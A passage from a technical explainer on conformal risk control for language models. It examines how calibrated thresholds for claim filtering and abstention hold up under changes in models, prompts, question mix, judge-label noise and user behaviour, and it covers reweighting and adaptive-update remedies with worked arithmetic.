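The model that wrote the answers was not the only thing that changed in the test. Mohri and Hashimoto had checked claims with Google and counted subjective statements as true, while GPT-5-nano counted a claim as false if the reference text didn't support it. GPT-4 had also answered without a reference. The result therefore shows that old labelled examples can give a bad threshold for a new system, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the change of model. An operator who reuses someone else's labels would face all of these differences.

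With only 50 examples, a small shortfall could also be due to chance. At a 90% target, the true factuality rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

### Inserted false claims

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims in the test answers, but not in the calibration answers, with plausible false ones. Using the question and the reference, GPT-5-nano altered each chosen claim to resemble a mistake that a model might make. It then judged whether it could have written the altered claim itself, and tried again if not.

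The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims. Factuality fell sharply as they replaced more, for all three scoring models and all three datasets. On mathematics, it dropped quickly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number is enough to make a step false. Very strict targets sometimes brought factuality back up, but only because the filter then removed most of the true claims too.

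The drop is so steep because the filter has to catch every false claim in an answer. Suppose an answer has 20 true claims and the test replaces five of them with false ones. If the filter has an 80% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, it catches all five only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time, far below a 90% target.

The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this situation, since the test answers no longer resemble the calibration answers. The test is also severe, because GPT-5-nano generated the false claims to be convincing, and few changes in real use would make half of a model's true claims false. Switching to a weaker model or more obscure topics could plausibly have a similar but milder effect.

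One possible repair is to insert false claims into the calibration answers too, so that the threshold allows for them. Chen and colleagues tried this with the rate in the test answers fixed at 25%:

| False claims inserted in calibration | Factuality on test answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | still far below the target |
| 25% | close to the target |
| 50% | at or above the target, with very strict filtering |

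The repair worked when the rate of inserted claims was at least as high in the calibration answers as in the test answers, but an operator would not normally know the test rate. It also left far more answers empty when both sets had 25% inserted claims than when neither had any, with the largest increase on mathematics. The scorers often gave inserted claims scores as high as those of true claims, so a threshold that removed the false claims also removed most of the true ones. Other methods reweight the calibration answers to resemble the new ones, but no threshold can separate claims that have the same scores.

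### Splitting, labelling and merging

The statistical method takes the list of claims and their labels as given, but both depend on the operator's choices. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different factuality scores. If a splitter treats "born in Munich in 1841" as one claim, a wrong city makes the whole claim false, and deleting it also removes the correct year. Changing the splitter after calibration can therefore make the old threshold unsuitable, even if the model stays the same.

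The guarantee also depends on who labels the claims, as it does for whole answers. Chen and colleagues had two students label 200 claims from biographies. The students agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, and GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and the other on 77%. By this measure, the model labels as well as another student, but disagreement on about a quarter of the claims is large compared with a 90% target.

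Random labelling errors may make the filter stricter. *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of models that describe images, reversed 15% of the calibration labels at random. The abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%, and the true error rate fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%. Marking a high-scoring true claim as false pushes the threshold up. A judge that regularly accepts plausible falsehoods could make the threshold too low. The paper notes this danger but tested only random errors.

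Merging the remaining claims can also introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that the merged text has exactly the same content as the claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this kind of process and found that the merged text was only 92.7% to 94.4% factual, although faithful splitting and merging should have given 100%. The researchers examined 20 samples with errors and traced five to the merging step. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims beside the merged text so users can compare them.

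### Information that deletion can't supply

Better source material can give the model the right date, while a filter can only remove a wrong one. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding the reference text consistently raised the share of answers with enough correct information. With the Wikipedia page in its prompt, Qwen3 4B did about as well on little-known people as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

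Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solution back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. At a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the filter had accounted for the links between steps, but only to 26% when it had not. The guarantee for the filtered solution doesn't cover the new claims the model adds when filling the gaps.

Choosing among whole answers avoids the gaps. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 20 answers to each question. GPT-4o rated each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones were right, and the product of these ratings gave the answer's score. The system then picks at random from the answers that score above a calibrated threshold, or abstains. If $m$ of the 20 answers pass, the probability of abstaining is

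$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times m/20}$$

The system therefore abstains 10% of the time when all 20 answers pass, 31% when five pass, and always when none do.

On MATH, deleting claims left a large number of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. With the new method, the solutions returned were complete more often as the target rose. On biographies, the new method abstained so often that GPT-5.4, as the judge, preferred the results of deletion on average. The biographies the new method returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. Choosing among 20 answers helps only if at least one is good, and there may be none when the model has little information about the person.

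## What happens to the guarantees when deployment differs from calibration

Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, and Learn then Test requires independent draws from one distribution. Deployment can break both assumptions. Users may ask a different mix of questions, or a new model version, system prompt or document source may change how often answers with a given score are right. Users may also change what they ask in response to the system's answers and refusals. If a judge model labelled the calibration answers, some of those labels may also have been wrong.

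Each of these breaks a different step of the proof, and researchers have measured some much more than others. But an operator who sees too many errors should first consider a more ordinary explanation.

### A missed target without any shift

Chen and Li tested conformal risk control on programming problems, with a target overall risk of 6.5%. They used 300 problems for calibration and 300 for testing. With the tighter of two token limits, the system gave wrong programs for 7.33% of the test problems. They then pooled the 600 problems and split them again at random 2,000 times. Across these splits, the rate of wrong programs averaged 6.26%, just under the target, with a standard deviation of 1.52 points. The original result was less than one standard deviation above that average.

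The theorem limits only the average risk over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set can have a true risk above the target. In the programming test, the rule placed the threshold at the 19th wrong calibration answer, counting down from the most confident. The two trained versions of the model had made only 21 and 26 calibration errors. If a few of those errors had been in the test half, the threshold would have been much lower or would not have existed.

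The test set adds its own noise. With $m$ test questions and a true risk of $R$, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}}$$

which is 1.4 points for a true risk of 6.3% and 300 questions. Testing on more questions reduces this noise, but it doesn't make an unlucky threshold any better. Only a larger calibration set makes unlucky thresholds rarer.

So 7.33% is not evidence of a shift. A measured 9.5% would be about two standard deviations above the average in this test. A measured 12% would be nearly four above, and chance would be a poor explanation for it.

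### A new mix of questions

Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, a system gives wrong answers to 2% of easy questions and 17% of hard ones. Four fifths of the calibration questions were easy. The overall risk is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 17\% = 5\%$$

Later, half of the questions are hard:

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 17\% = 9.5\%$$

The model, the score and the error rate on each kind of question are the same as before. This is *covariate shift*, in which the questions come from a new distribution but the chance of an error on any given question is unchanged. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of hard questions adds 1.5 percentage points of risk.

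The proof of conformal risk control assumes that the new question's loss is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ losses. Here the new question is hard half the time, while only a fifth of the calibration questions were, so its loss is more likely to be one of the large ones. The same arithmetic applies to selective risk, except that the weights are the hard and easy questions' shares of the answers the system gives. A system that abstains on most hard questions is therefore less affected by the shift.

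Calibrating on an easy set can result in no threshold. Chen and Li's smaller model made so few errors on DAPO, a set of mathematics problems, that the rule for a 6.5% risk target let it submit every completed answer. On DAPO test problems, the overall risk stayed below the target, at 5.0% or 6.3% depending on the token limit. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the same rule gave risks of 9.8% and 12.8%. Calibrating on Omni-MATH lowered these risks to 3.7% and 5.8%. The two sets differ in more than difficulty, so some of the increase may come from a change in what the scores mean.

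### A threshold for each group

*Group-conditional* control aims to keep the risk below the target within each kind of question. If it succeeds, the overall risk also stays below the target whatever the mix of questions, because a weighted average of numbers below 10% is always below 10%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a single threshold on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

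The target was a selective risk of 10%, with 95% confidence. The paper calls the method conformal risk control, but it uses the exact binomial limit, so its guarantee is the same kind as Learn then Test's. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the calibration set, while the test set was half hard and only 17% easy. The paper defines difficulty by a different model's score, to keep it separate from the score that the threshold uses. The table gives the share of 500 random trials in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong.

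| Model | Base error rate | One threshold | A threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3% | 39% | 7% |

With 95% confidence, one would hope to see at most 5%. The group thresholds met this for two of the three models.

Some of the failures in the "one threshold" column don't come from the shift, because a single threshold missed the target in 9% to 11% of trials even without one. A more likely cause of these failures is that Salem and colleagues picked the most lenient of 100 thresholds that passed, without correcting for the search. They blame the small calibration set, but the exact limit is valid at any sample size for a threshold fixed in advance. Chance in the test half adds more failures. Many of the misses were probably small. In a version of the test that defined difficulty by each model's own score,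 Qwen missed the target in 47% of trials, but its average error rate was 9.9%.

The full method arranges the groups in a tree. The system first checks a question against the threshold for its most specific group and, if the question fails, tries the next broader group. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% failure probability among all the groups. Even without a shift, the full method reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma.

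Most of the safety seems to come from that caution and little from the grouping. Salem and colleagues checked this by tuning a single threshold to answer exactly as many questions as the tree did, then comparing the two methods on the group that missed the target most often. In five of six comparisons, the results were within sampling noise of each other. The exception was Gemma under the shift, where the worst group missed in 8.6% of trials with the single threshold and 5.4% with the tree. The grouping is still useful because it finds a cautious setting automatically, whereas the single threshold had to be tuned using the tree's answer rate.

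Each group also needs its own labeled answers. To certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence, a single group needs at least 29 accepted answers without an error. If five groups share the 5% failure probability, each needs 44. Salem and colleagues mention a benchmark whose 57 subjects and three difficulty levels would make 171 groups. Each would need 78 error-free answers, or more than 13,000 in total. In practice, most such groups are too small to certify, so their questions use a threshold set for a broader group.

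The protection covers changes in the mix of known groups, but it fails if the questions within a group change. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on easy questions alone and tested it on hard ones, 23.3% of its answers were wrong. The opposite mismatch causes needless rejections rather than errors. When difficulty was defined by the model's own score, a threshold calibrated on hard questions rejected every easy question, although one calibrated on easy questions could have let the model answer all of them with under 1% wrong.

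### A changed link between score and correctness

The meaning of the scores can change even when users keep asking the same questions. The calibration losses then come from the old system, while the loss on a new case comes from the new system. Swapping an old case with a new one therefore changes the joint probability, even if both questions came from the same log on the same day.

Changing the prompt can be enough to break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3 4B with one prompt, targeting a selective risk of 10%, and kept that threshold while they changed the prompt's wording. They then recalibrated with the new prompt for the same target.

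| Prompt | Old threshold: answered / wrong | New threshold: answered / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% / 7.3% | 86.9% / 7.3% |
| Formal academic wording | 90.0% / 7.8% | 90.0% / 7.8% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 67.4% / 20.3% | 36.0% / 6.7% |

The formal wording made almost no difference, but asking for reasoning raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. Salem and colleagues say that this prompt spreads the model's probability over more options, which raises its uncertainty scores even on questions it gets right. That would explain the lower answer rate but not the higher error rate, which could only occur if answers with the same score were wrong more often under this prompt.

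A monitor that tracked only the topics of incoming questions would have missed this change. The fall in the answer rate from 87% to 67% would have been a clue. But an operator can't rely on seeing such a drop, because a model update that makes wrong answers more confident raises the answer rate, which may look like an improvement.

This evidence comes from one small model and one benchmark, and there are even fewer measurements of the other changes. The main ones are tests of claim filters on answers from another model and on answers with inserted false claims. Salem and colleagues also compressed their models to 8-bit and 4-bit precision and found average error rates of 7% or less. However, they recalibrated at each precision, so their results don't show whether a threshold set before compression would still work afterward.

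### Users who respond to the system

The proof assumes that the questions are fixed before anyone chooses a threshold. In a live system, the threshold can affect which questions users ask, because a user who reads "I don't know" may rephrase and try again.

Suppose each attempt has a 55% chance of a right answer, a 5% chance of a wrong one and a 40% chance of an abstention. Users who get an abstention rephrase up to twice, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a user ends up with a wrong answer is then

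$$5\% \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2) = 7.8\%$$

The system still meets a 5% target when measured per request, but not when measured per user with a question. Assuming that attempts are independent understates the problem in one respect, because declined questions tend to be harder and later attempts would probably go wrong more often. It also overstates the problem in another, because a system that declines one wording will often decline the next.

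Treating a question and all its rephrasings as a single case to repair this would break the other condition of conformal risk control, that the loss must not rise as the threshold gets stricter. A stricter threshold could cause an error by rejecting a right first answer and accepting a wrong second one. The operator would also need to know what users would have typed after abstentions that never happened.

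Users' trust in a system can also change the questions they ask it. People who find that it handles simple requests well may give it harder ones. Recalibrating on the new questions gives a new threshold, and users may change their questions again in response. There seem to be no measurements of this effect for language models with a conformal threshold, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

### Labels from a judge that makes mistakes

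Wrong labels invalidate only the last step of the proof, from the judge's marks to actual errors. If the same judge would mark future answers in the same way, the guarantee still holds for errors as the judge marks them.

Let $e$ be the true share of wrong answers among those the system gives. The judge passes a share $m$ of the wrong answers and fails a share $f$ of the right ones. The error rate it measures is

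$$\hat e = (1-m)\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

Right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small $f$ has a large effect on the measured error rate. Suppose $e = 5\%$. If the judge passes 40% of the wrong answers and fails just over 2% of the right ones, the two kinds of mistake cancel and the measured error rate is still about 5%. If the judge instead flips 5% of all labels at random, the measured rate is 9.5%, and the operator sets a stricter threshold than necessary.

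Experiments with random flips match this. Salem and colleagues flipped some of Qwen's calibration labels and kept the test labels clean:

| Labels flipped | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

The collapse at 10% follows from the formula. With $m = f = 10\%$, even a perfect set of answers looks 10% wrong, so a 10% target can be met only by luck. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to accept a judge model's choice between two answers, was tested with up to 20% of labels flipped. The true error rate stayed below its 10% target throughout and fell as the noise increased, but at 20% noise many of the systems accepted almost nothing.

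Both papers describe this as a safe way to fail, and it is when the mistakes are random. But a judge model's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because the judge may share the answering model's misconceptions or pass any answer that sounds plausible. If it passes 40% of the wrong answers and never fails a right one, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 16.7%. Neither experiment includes such a judge, nor does the earlier test of flipped labels on image descriptions, so the reassuring results cover only random mistakes.

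An operator can apply the same statistics to the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes using a human-labeled sample to set a threshold on the judge's uncertainty, so that the error rate on the verdicts it gives stays below a limit with high probability. When the judge is uncertain, it first searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person. If at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong, the true overall risk can exceed the measured risk by about 5 points at most, which is as much as many targets allow in total. People also have to label the cases the judge passes on, because leaving them out would remove the hardest answers from the calibration set. Like any other threshold, the judge's can fail when the answering model changes, because the new model may make mistakes that the judge handles less well.

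### The bound on lost coverage

A general bound limits how much coverage prediction sets can lose when exchangeability is violated. The bound uses the *total variation distance*, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, write $Z$ for the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ for the same sequence after calibration case $i$ and the new case have traded places. For ordinary conformal prediction, they prove that

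$$P(\text{set contains the right answer}) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)$$

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee holds. The general version gives more weight to calibration cases believed to resemble the new one.

When the cases are independent, each distance in the sum is at most $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case $i$ and that of the new case. In the example with easy and hard questions, moving from 80/20 to 50/50 gives $d = 0.3$, so coverage could fall by up to 51 percentage points. A prediction set built for 95% coverage would then be guaranteed only 44%.

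Chen and Li prove a similar result for their form of conformal risk control. The expected risk after a shift is at most $\alpha + d$. In the example, this bound is 35%, while the actual risk was 9.5%. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every added question gets a wrong answer.

An operator usually cannot compute this bound, because the distance covers questions together with their right answers, and nobody has labelled the new questions yet. Unlabelled data can only set a minimum for the distance. If the confidence scores on new questions differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of 0.2, the full distance could be anything from 0.2 to 1. Text makes the distance even harder to estimate. Almost no question appears twice word for word, so a naive comparison of two samples would give a distance near 1 even if both came from the same source.

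Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version that compares only the nonconformity scores of the right answers. This reduces each case to a single number, but computing that number still requires the right answer. Chen and Li's tighter version adds to $\alpha$ only the largest increase, at any threshold, in the share of questions that receive a wrong answer. Estimating that increase takes labelled answers from the new source, and an operator who has those can measure the risk directly, without the bound.

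The distance also doesn't indicate whether a change will raise or lower the risk. If all the questions in the example became easy, the distance would be 0.2 and the risk would fall to 2%. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. They recommend relying on the result where the operator has some idea beforehand of how the data will change, such as a gradual drift over time. In their data on electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a substantial stretch.

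Detecting a shift is much easier than predicting how much harm it will do. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks that all went through the same change when COVID-19 arrived. The loss of coverage ranged from negligible to catastrophic, but standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks alike and couldn't identify the worst cases. How heavily a model relied on its single most important input was a better predictor. However, these were decision-tree models, and Lee reports that the diagnostic doesn't detect the failures seen in neural networks, so it offers little help with language models.

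### Matched data and transfers between datasets

Kotte's comparison of matched and shifted data is the largest for language models. It covers six open models (Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) and eight datasets that range from very easy to very hard. The error rates below are averages over the five smaller models.

| Dataset | Task | Base error rate |
|---|---|---|
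| JSON-Extract | fill in fields from a document | 3.3% |
| MMLU humanities | multiple choice | 33.3% |
| CoNLL-2003 | find names in news text | 35.6% |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 44.1% |
| WNUT-17 | find names in social media posts | 48.0% |
| MMLU STEM | multiple choice | 51.6% |
| Few-NERD | find names in Wikipedia text | 54.0% |
| NQ Open | questions from Google searches | 80.4% |

For the tasks that extract names or fields, the error is a graded loss that counts both missed and wrongly added items.

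Kotte looked for thresholds that would keep the selective risk below a target between 5% and 20%, with 90% confidence, in 716 settings. Each setting combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target. Calibration and test cases came from random splits of the same dataset. Depending on the statistical bound, 51, 72 or 80 settings had a threshold that passed, and none of these exceeded its target on the test data. Over five different splits, each bound had one violation, out of 261, 361 and 409 certified cases respectively. All three violations came from the same model, dataset, score and split.

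That is far better than the 10% failure rate the guarantee allows, but it is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the bounds are cautious, and about nine in ten settings were never certified. Second, most of the settings that passed had errors that varied little from case to case, which is typical of an easy task such as JSON extraction. At a 10% target, JSON extraction was the only task that passed for every size of Qwen2.5.

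For the transfers, Kotte set a threshold for a 10% target on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. The error ranges in the last column cover only the runs that missed the target.

| Transfer | Base error rate on new data | Runs above target | Wrong among answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL to WNUT | 40–53% | 5 of 6 | 19–67% |
| CoNLL to Few-NERD | 43–63% | 5 of 6 | 27–100% |
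| TriviaQA to NQ Open | 75–84% | 4 of 4 | 39–56% |

Fourteen of the 16 runs missed the target, usually by a wide margin. The two exceptions were both runs of Gemma 3 4B, which answered almost nothing. In several runs, the answers that passed the threshold were wrong about as often as the model's answers overall, or more often, so the threshold was no longer selecting for correct answers.

The 0 violations and the 14 violations in 16 transfers come from different settings, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. Kotte reports no certified 10% threshold for any Qwen2.5 model on CoNLL or TriviaQA, even with matched data, and 11 of the 16 transfers involve those models. The transfers also change both the mix of questions and the link between score and correctness, and the new datasets have very high error rates. By the minimum-abstention formula, even a system with a perfect uncertainty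 score would have to decline between 33% and 82% of the new questions. The transfers are good evidence that a threshold doesn't carry over to a much harder task, but weaker evidence of how quickly a sound guarantee weakens. The first conclusion fits the missed recall targets that Bakman and colleagues found when they moved thresholds between datasets.

Two milder tests come closer to that question. In one, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset, in its original order, and tested on the rest. CoNLL is sorted by publication date and TriviaQA by source document, so the topics drift a little. A fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings. In the other, Kotte repeated high-error cases in the test data so that they appeared up to three times as often, and the share of settings that missed their target rose from 8% to 56%. Both results come from the study's original run, and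 the paper gives few details. A fixed threshold failed in more than half of the settings in both tests, even though the task, model and prompt stayed the same.

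## Reweighting, online adjustment and monitoring

If the mix of questions changes after calibration, an operator can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This reweighting requires a sample of the new questions. The system can also adjust its threshold as it runs, or keep testing whether the threshold is still safe, but both methods require the operator to learn soon after each answer whether it was wrong.

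### Weighting calibration questions by the density ratio

The earlier system gives wrong answers to 2% of easy questions and 17% of hard ones. Its calibration set has 400 easy and 100 hard questions, but half of the new questions are hard. A question's *density ratio* is how common it is among the new questions divided by how common it was in the calibration set. This is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an easy question and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one.

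The calibration set contains 8 wrong answers to easy questions and 17 to hard ones, so the unweighted risk is 25/500, or 5%. Weighting each question by its density ratio gives

$$\frac{8 \times 0.625 + 17 \times 2.5}{400 \times 0.625 + 100 \times 2.5} = \frac{47.5}{500} = 9.5\%$$

which is the true overall risk on the new mix. The operator can then raise the threshold until the weighted risk is back at 5%.

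Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues brought this idea into conformal prediction in 2019. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe how it works. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the $n$ calibration scores a weight of $1/(n+1)$ and reserves the same weight for the new question, whose score it treats as infinite. The weighted version uses

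$$p_i = \frac{r(x_i)}{r(x_1) + \cdots + r(x_n) + r(x_{n+1})}$$

where $r(x)$ is the density ratio of question $x$, and $x_{n+1}$ is the new question. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of the calibration scores up to that point add up to $1-\alpha$. If the ratios are exact, the coverage guarantee holds for the new mix.

The guarantee also requires that only the distribution of questions has changed, and that the right answer to any given question is distributed as before. If users ask the same questions but the operator edits the prompt, every density ratio is 1, so the threshold doesn't change. Reweighting would therefore not have lowered Qwen3 4B's error rate when a request for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20%.

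Uneven weights also use up labels. A common measure of how many equally weighted questions a weighted set is worth is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + \cdots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + \cdots + w_n^2}$$

In the example, the 500 labelled questions have an effective sample size of 320. If only 10 of them had been hard, each hard question would have a weight of 25 and the effective sample size would be about 39. If none had been hard, no weights could make up for the missing cases.

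### Estimating the ratios from text

Real questions aren't marked as easy or hard, so density ratios have to be estimated, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. This requires no labels on the new questions. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of being new, its ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

This works poorly on raw text, because text varies in so many ways that the estimates become unreliable. A single extreme ratio can also make a prediction set useless. Suppose the ratios of 500 calibration questions add up to 500. A new question with a ratio above 56 gets more than 10% of the total weight, so the weights of the calibration scores can't add up to 90%, and the set has to include every option.

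DS-CP, a method from Lin, Li and colleagues, deals with both problems. It turns each question into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and estimates the ratios from these vectors. It then replaces each new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives one threshold for the whole batch of new questions.

The replacement also makes the method more cautious when few calibration questions are relevant. With only 10 hard questions in 500, the largest weight is 25, which brings the total weight to 525. A 90% threshold must then cover 472.5 of the 500 units of calibration weight, or 94.5%.

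Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. They used 16 older open models and a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models had coverage below the target on more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage and left fewer pairs far below the target, but its prediction sets were modestly larger. The paper shows these results in charts without stating the percentages.

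Coverage rose most where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it was already high enough. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method corrects for the shift rather than simply enlarging every set, but enlarging every set would produce a similar pattern, since coverage of 70% has more room to rise than coverage of 95%. They also found that reducing the extra weight at the top of the scale lowered coverage, so part of the improvement comes from added caution. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal prediction, using a stricter target to match the average set size, would show how much the density ratios contribute.

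In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues use density ratios to filter false claims from long answers. Their method updates the ratios as new questions arrive, without waiting for a complete batch. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the actual hallucination rate and the target that approaches zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration samples grow. They report better results than existing methods on three datasets, including one built from real users' prompts.

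Weights based on questions can't fix every failure of a claim filter. They would not have helped when Chen and colleagues inserted false claims into test answers, because the questions stayed the same.

### When the weights are unknown

A system that answers almost nothing can meet any limit on errors, so an operator may also want to guarantee a minimum answer rate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study when both guarantees are possible after a shift. The operator uses $n$ labelled old questions to estimate how often accepted answers are wrong, and $m$ unlabelled new ones to estimate how many answers a threshold would accept. The method either returns a threshold with both guarantees or certifies none.

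Success depends on the *slack*, roughly how far the required answer rate $\beta$ is below the highest rate that would keep errors within the limit. With known density ratios, the method needs a slack of about

$$s \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{m}}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how the risk behaves near that highest rate. Halving the slack therefore takes about four times as many questions of both kinds, and simulations gave nearly the same relation for labelled questions. If the operator has to estimate the ratios, their errors add a third term.

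Thresholds are certified far less often when the ratios have to be estimated. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version with exact ratios certified a threshold in 583 and the version with estimated ratios in 8. Neither version broke its guarantees. A weighted conformal method with no joint guarantee clearly broke the limits in 40 settings, and a method that treated its estimates as correct did so in 662.

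Liu and colleagues then tried to move a threshold from SQuAD, where the questions are about Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, where they are about news articles. The method did not certify any threshold. This was probably correct, because a later analysis estimated that the highest answer rate possible within the error limit was below the required rate throughout the range they tested. A fixed threshold gives no such warning, and most of the fixed thresholds that Kotte moved between datasets accepted answers at error rates far above the target.

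They also prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the density ratios, no number of samples is enough in general. Suppose, for example, that a model is wrong on half of the calibration questions, in a pattern that nobody can learn from the questions' text. The new questions might all come from the half it gets right or all from the half it gets wrong. The density ratios are at most 2 in both cases. If no question appears twice, the unlabelled new questions also look the same in both cases, although the error rate is 0% in one and 100% in the other.

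The practical version of their method avoids this by assuming that the shift changes only the proportions of predefined groups. Group-conditional control relies on a similar assumption and has the same weakness.

### Adjusting the level after every question

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021. It makes no assumption about how questions change, but someone has to tell the system after each prediction whether it was wrong. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, give the update as

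$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ is the level the system uses for question $t$. The step size is $\gamma$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A lower level gives larger prediction sets. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

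The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over $T$ questions, everything between the first and last level cancels:

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Dividing by $\gamma T$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The level can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the system includes every option, can't miss, and the level rises at the next step. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the system must miss and the level falls. No step is longer than $\gamma$, so the level always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha$, this gives

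$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

For a target of 0.1, a step of 0.01 and 5,000 questions, the bound is 0.91/50, or 0.018. The miss rate can be up to 1.8 percentage points below the target, when the level ends near its maximum, but only 0.2 points above it, because the level starts at 0.1 and can't end below −0.01. The number of misses is therefore between 409 and 511.

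The bound holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so random scores would also satisfy the bound, but the sets would be larger or less useful.

### A good average with one bad week

The same update can control a system that abstains. An error then means giving a wrong answer, and $\alpha_t$ is the target for overall risk that conformal risk control uses to choose the threshold. The upper half of the bound still applies, because a system that abstains on everything makes no errors.

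Suppose this system receives 500 questions a week for ten weeks, with the same target and step size. Its calibration set has a base error rate of 24%, so the system answers every question at any level above 0.24. The questions in the first two weeks are easy, and it makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers. The level rises by 0.01 × (100 − 20) = 0.8, to 0.9.

In the third week, the questions become hard and the model gets 40% of them wrong. Each question now lowers the level by 0.003 on average. The level has to fall from 0.9 to 0.24 before the system declines any questions, which takes about 220 questions and 88 errors. By the end of the week, the system has made 130 errors and the level is back at 0.1.

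| Weeks | Questions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 500 | 130 | 26% |
| 4–10 | 3,500 | 350 | 10% |
| All | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

The average is exactly on target, but users in the third week received wrong answers to more than a quarter of their questions. The guarantee would still hold if the results were worse. For prediction sets, the level can fall from 1.01 to −0.01, so any stretch of questions can contain up to 102 more misses than the target implies.

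A larger step shortens the bad period. With a step of 0.05, the maximum excess drops from 102 misses to 22. But each miss then lowers the level by 0.045, so three in a row would take it from its normal 0.1 to below zero, where the system includes every option, or declines every question if it abstains. An operator could also cap the level, which in this example would have stopped it from climbing far past the point where the system answers every question.

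As with conformal risk control, the target limits only the overall risk, so the error rate among the answers given can be higher.

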